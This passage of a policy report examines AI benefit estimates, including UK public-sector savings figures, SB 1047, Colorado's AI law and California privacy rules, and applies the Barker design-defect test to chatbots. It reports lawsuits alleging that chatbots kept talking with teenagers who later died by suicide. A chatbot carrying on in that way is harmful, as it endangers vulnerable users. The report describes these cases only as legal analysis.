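The UK government published its own, larger estimate in January 2025 in *Archaic tech sees public sector miss £45 billion annual savings*. DSIT, the British science and technology department, later broke the figure down into £36 billion from simplifying and automating work, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. Officials analysed central government, the health service and the police and scaled the result up to the whole public sector, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings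 target*.

It took outsiders months to find out how the £36 billion figure was calculated. Civil Service World's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* reports that Lord Agnew, a former minister, asked for a breakdown in the House of Lords. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports that Politico journalists used freedom of information requests to obtain one of the underlying estimates, that 62% of an administrative assistant's work is routine. According to the department's note on its method, quoted by the technology news site Verdict, the analysis "solely considers the routine nature of tasks" and not whether existing AI could do them. It could therefore count a task like opening the post, which is routine but which a chatbot can't do.

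A later estimate, in the Government Digital Service's *Digital and Data Benefits framework*, covers only the civil service. Officials put the potential saving at £6.3 billion a year after a language model read 200,000 job descriptions. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025), whose team included a government researcher, used a similar method on 193,497 civil service vacancies. The framework equates £5.2 billion of the saving to 5.2 million working hours, or £1,000 an hour. The hours may be weekly, which would give a plausible £19 an hour, but anyone who copied the published numbers into a business case would be wrong by a factor of about 50. The framework covers only benefits, as Digital Watch's *Government Digital Service and DSIT publish Digital and Data Benefits framework* points out, and officials are supposed to use it alongside the Treasury's general guide to appraising projects.

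*AI could be the key*, a post by Burgess on Google's blog, reports research that Google Cloud commissioned from the consultancy Public First. Public First surveyed 415 public-sector workers, and the research suggested savings of up to £38 billion a year by 2030. The three forecasts of £36 billion, £37 billion and £38 billion cover different kinds of saving, so they don't confirm one another. Nobody producing them timed staff doing the same work with and without AI.

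The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined the claims in *Rewiring the state* (June 2026), published 17 months after the £45 billion figure. The committee questioned whether enough evidence supported the claimed savings, according to Londonwide LMCs' *Parliamentary reports on frailty and the role of technology* (2026), a summary for London's family doctors.

For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to discuss 13 uses of AI in policing. The organisers asked about the risk of racial bias, but the groups kept returning to whether each tool worked, whether it would bring a real benefit, and who would get it. The groups rejected only three uses outright. Jorgensen and colleagues add that police forces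 rarely evaluate such tools or publish the results, and that evaluations of software for predicting where crime will happen have found no evidence that it prevents crime.

### What regulation would cost in California and Colorado

When American states debate AI laws, people often cite the benefits of AI as something the law would destroy. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have made developers write and follow safety plans for models costing over $100 million to train. That August, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. OpenAI told the bill's author that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Both companies were judging the risks and benefits of a law, and neither put a figure on them.

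Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That figure indicates how much the state had at stake, but it doesn't estimate how much the state would lose under the bill. His main objection was that the bill singled out models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

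Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about its effect on the industry. Business groups warned of lost jobs and investment, and in August 2025 the legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026. Legislators also need to know what the law would be worth to people whom a faulty system would have turned down, which even an accurate forecast of compliance costs leaves out.

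A cost estimate may have had more influence on California's privacy regulator. State law requires an economic analysis of any major regulation, and in 2024 the regulator estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost $3.5 billion in the first year. Business groups quoted that figure widely but said less about the large benefits the same analysis forecast from reduced cybercrime. In 2025 the regulator narrowed the rules and announced that the first-year cost would fall by more than half.

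Legislators also hear how vendors' claims turn out. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) describes software that Toronto used in 2022 to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe. The developer claimed 90% accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe. Both numbers can be true. If the water is unsafe on 10 days in 100, software that misses six of them and wrongly closes the beach on four safe days is right 90% of the time, the same as software that never closes the beach.

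The committee's paper also covers a study of 47 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or succeed in a job. The researchers concluded that such tools often fall well short of their promised benefits, and that developers and users should have to show that the tools do no harm. California courts already place a similar burden on manufacturers.

### Defective design in court

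The rule comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on a building site when the load began to shift. He jumped off, and falling timber injured him. He argued that the loader should have had outriggers (extending legs that steady a machine) and other protection.

The California Supreme Court held that a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the injured person shows that the design caused the injury and the maker fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The court put this burden on makers largely because they have most of the technical evidence. Jurors can consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have made the product worse. Most other states require the injured person to show that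 a reasonable safer design existed.

Under this test, the benefit that counts is the design's, not the whole product's. The maker of a loader has to explain what users would lose if it added outriggers, and can't win by proving that loaders help people build houses faster. Similarly, the maker of a chatbot might have to defend letting a conversation continue after a user describes a plan for suicide. The harm of cutting off someone who finds the conversation helpful would count, but the chatbot's value to people writing essays would not. A developer could measure that harm by testing different designs on its own users, and a court could order it to hand over the results.

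Lawyers have already used this test in chatbot cases. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide claim that ChatGPT's design was defective under both parts of the test. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California that November. Such claims must overcome other defences before anyone weighs benefits, including the arguments that a chatbot is a service, not a product, and that its output is protected speech.

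In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida made an early ruling on those defences under that state's law. The case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using the Character.AI app. The judge treated the app as a product for the purposes of the design claims and allowed those claims to continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case. By then, no court had required a chatbot's developer to prove the chatbot's benefits under Barker, so no benefit estimate had been tested that way.

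### Whether the figures changed the decisions

Showing that a benefit figure distorted a decision requires evidence that decision-makers had it in time, that it was wrong or one-sided, that they relied on it, and that a better figure would have changed their decision. In these cases, wrong or one-sided figures are easy to find, but there is little evidence on whether decision-makers relied on them or would have decided differently with better ones.

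| Decision | How the figure was involved | An explanation that doesn't need the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU postpones high-risk duties | The Commission calculated it after companies had asked for a delay | Standards and national authorities were late |
| Britain promotes AI in public services | Ministers quoted it in announcements | The government needed savings anyway |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | He counted AI companies but cited no cost estimate | Lobbying, and doubts about the bill's design |
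| California narrows its privacy rules | Opponents quoted it, and the regulator then published a lower one | Lobbying by business |

The privacy rules are the most plausible example, because the estimate came first, opponents used it, and the regulator reported the change in the same terms. But the opponents would have lobbied without the estimate, so it is hard to know how much the estimate contributed.

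Competition between countries can explain looser rules even where nobody has published an estimate of the benefits. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025 and replaced it with one aimed at American dominance, without estimating the gains. M-25-21 opens with the same aim. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, many European leaders feared that regulation was pushing EU productivity further behind the United States and China, a fear that could persuade them to loosen rules without a survey of 44 companies.

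Administrative delay explains the EU's new dates well, but not the rest of the package. Companies don't need technical standards to train their staff or register a system in a database, yet the Commission also proposed dropping those duties. Lobbying and the push to cut red tape better explain those proposals. Lobbying is also hard to separate from the figures, since the companies that wanted lighter rules answered the survey used to estimate the value of those rules.

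In Britain, a forecast of AI savings would clearly matter if the Treasury cut a department's budget by the forecast amount. Verdict reports that departments have targets to cut some of their spending by 10% to 15%, and that the finance minister expected to remove 10,000 civil service jobs. Governments short of money set targets like these without AI. But if the savings don't arrive, the forecasts will have made the cuts look less painful than they are.

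The figures may only make a decision easier to defend after it has been made. The study of state committees found that policymakers were already inclined to discuss benefits more fully than risks. Estimates in pounds or euros make that emphasis look official, while harms without estimates are described only in words such as "proportionate". This difference in presentation would be a distortion even if the EU would have postponed the duties anyway, because it hides the harm the delay may cause from the people who have to live with it.

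*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for scoring the AI policies of eight jurisdictions, with public benefit as a separate heading from risk. It covers what the policies provide on paper, not what they achieve, so comparing countries won't settle the matter yet.

In March 2026, the Jacques Delors Centre urged the European Parliament to request an impact assessment for the half of the digital package that covers data and privacy. If Parliament did so, researchers could see whether that half changed more during the legislative process than the AI half, which had no assessment.

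American agencies could provide stronger evidence of whether benefit estimates affect their decisions by publishing their assessments of both the AI projects they approved and those they rejected. If the rejected projects had estimated benefits as large as the approved ones, at similar risk, the estimates probably made little difference. If the approved projects had much larger estimated benefits, the next step would be to check how many of them produced those benefits.
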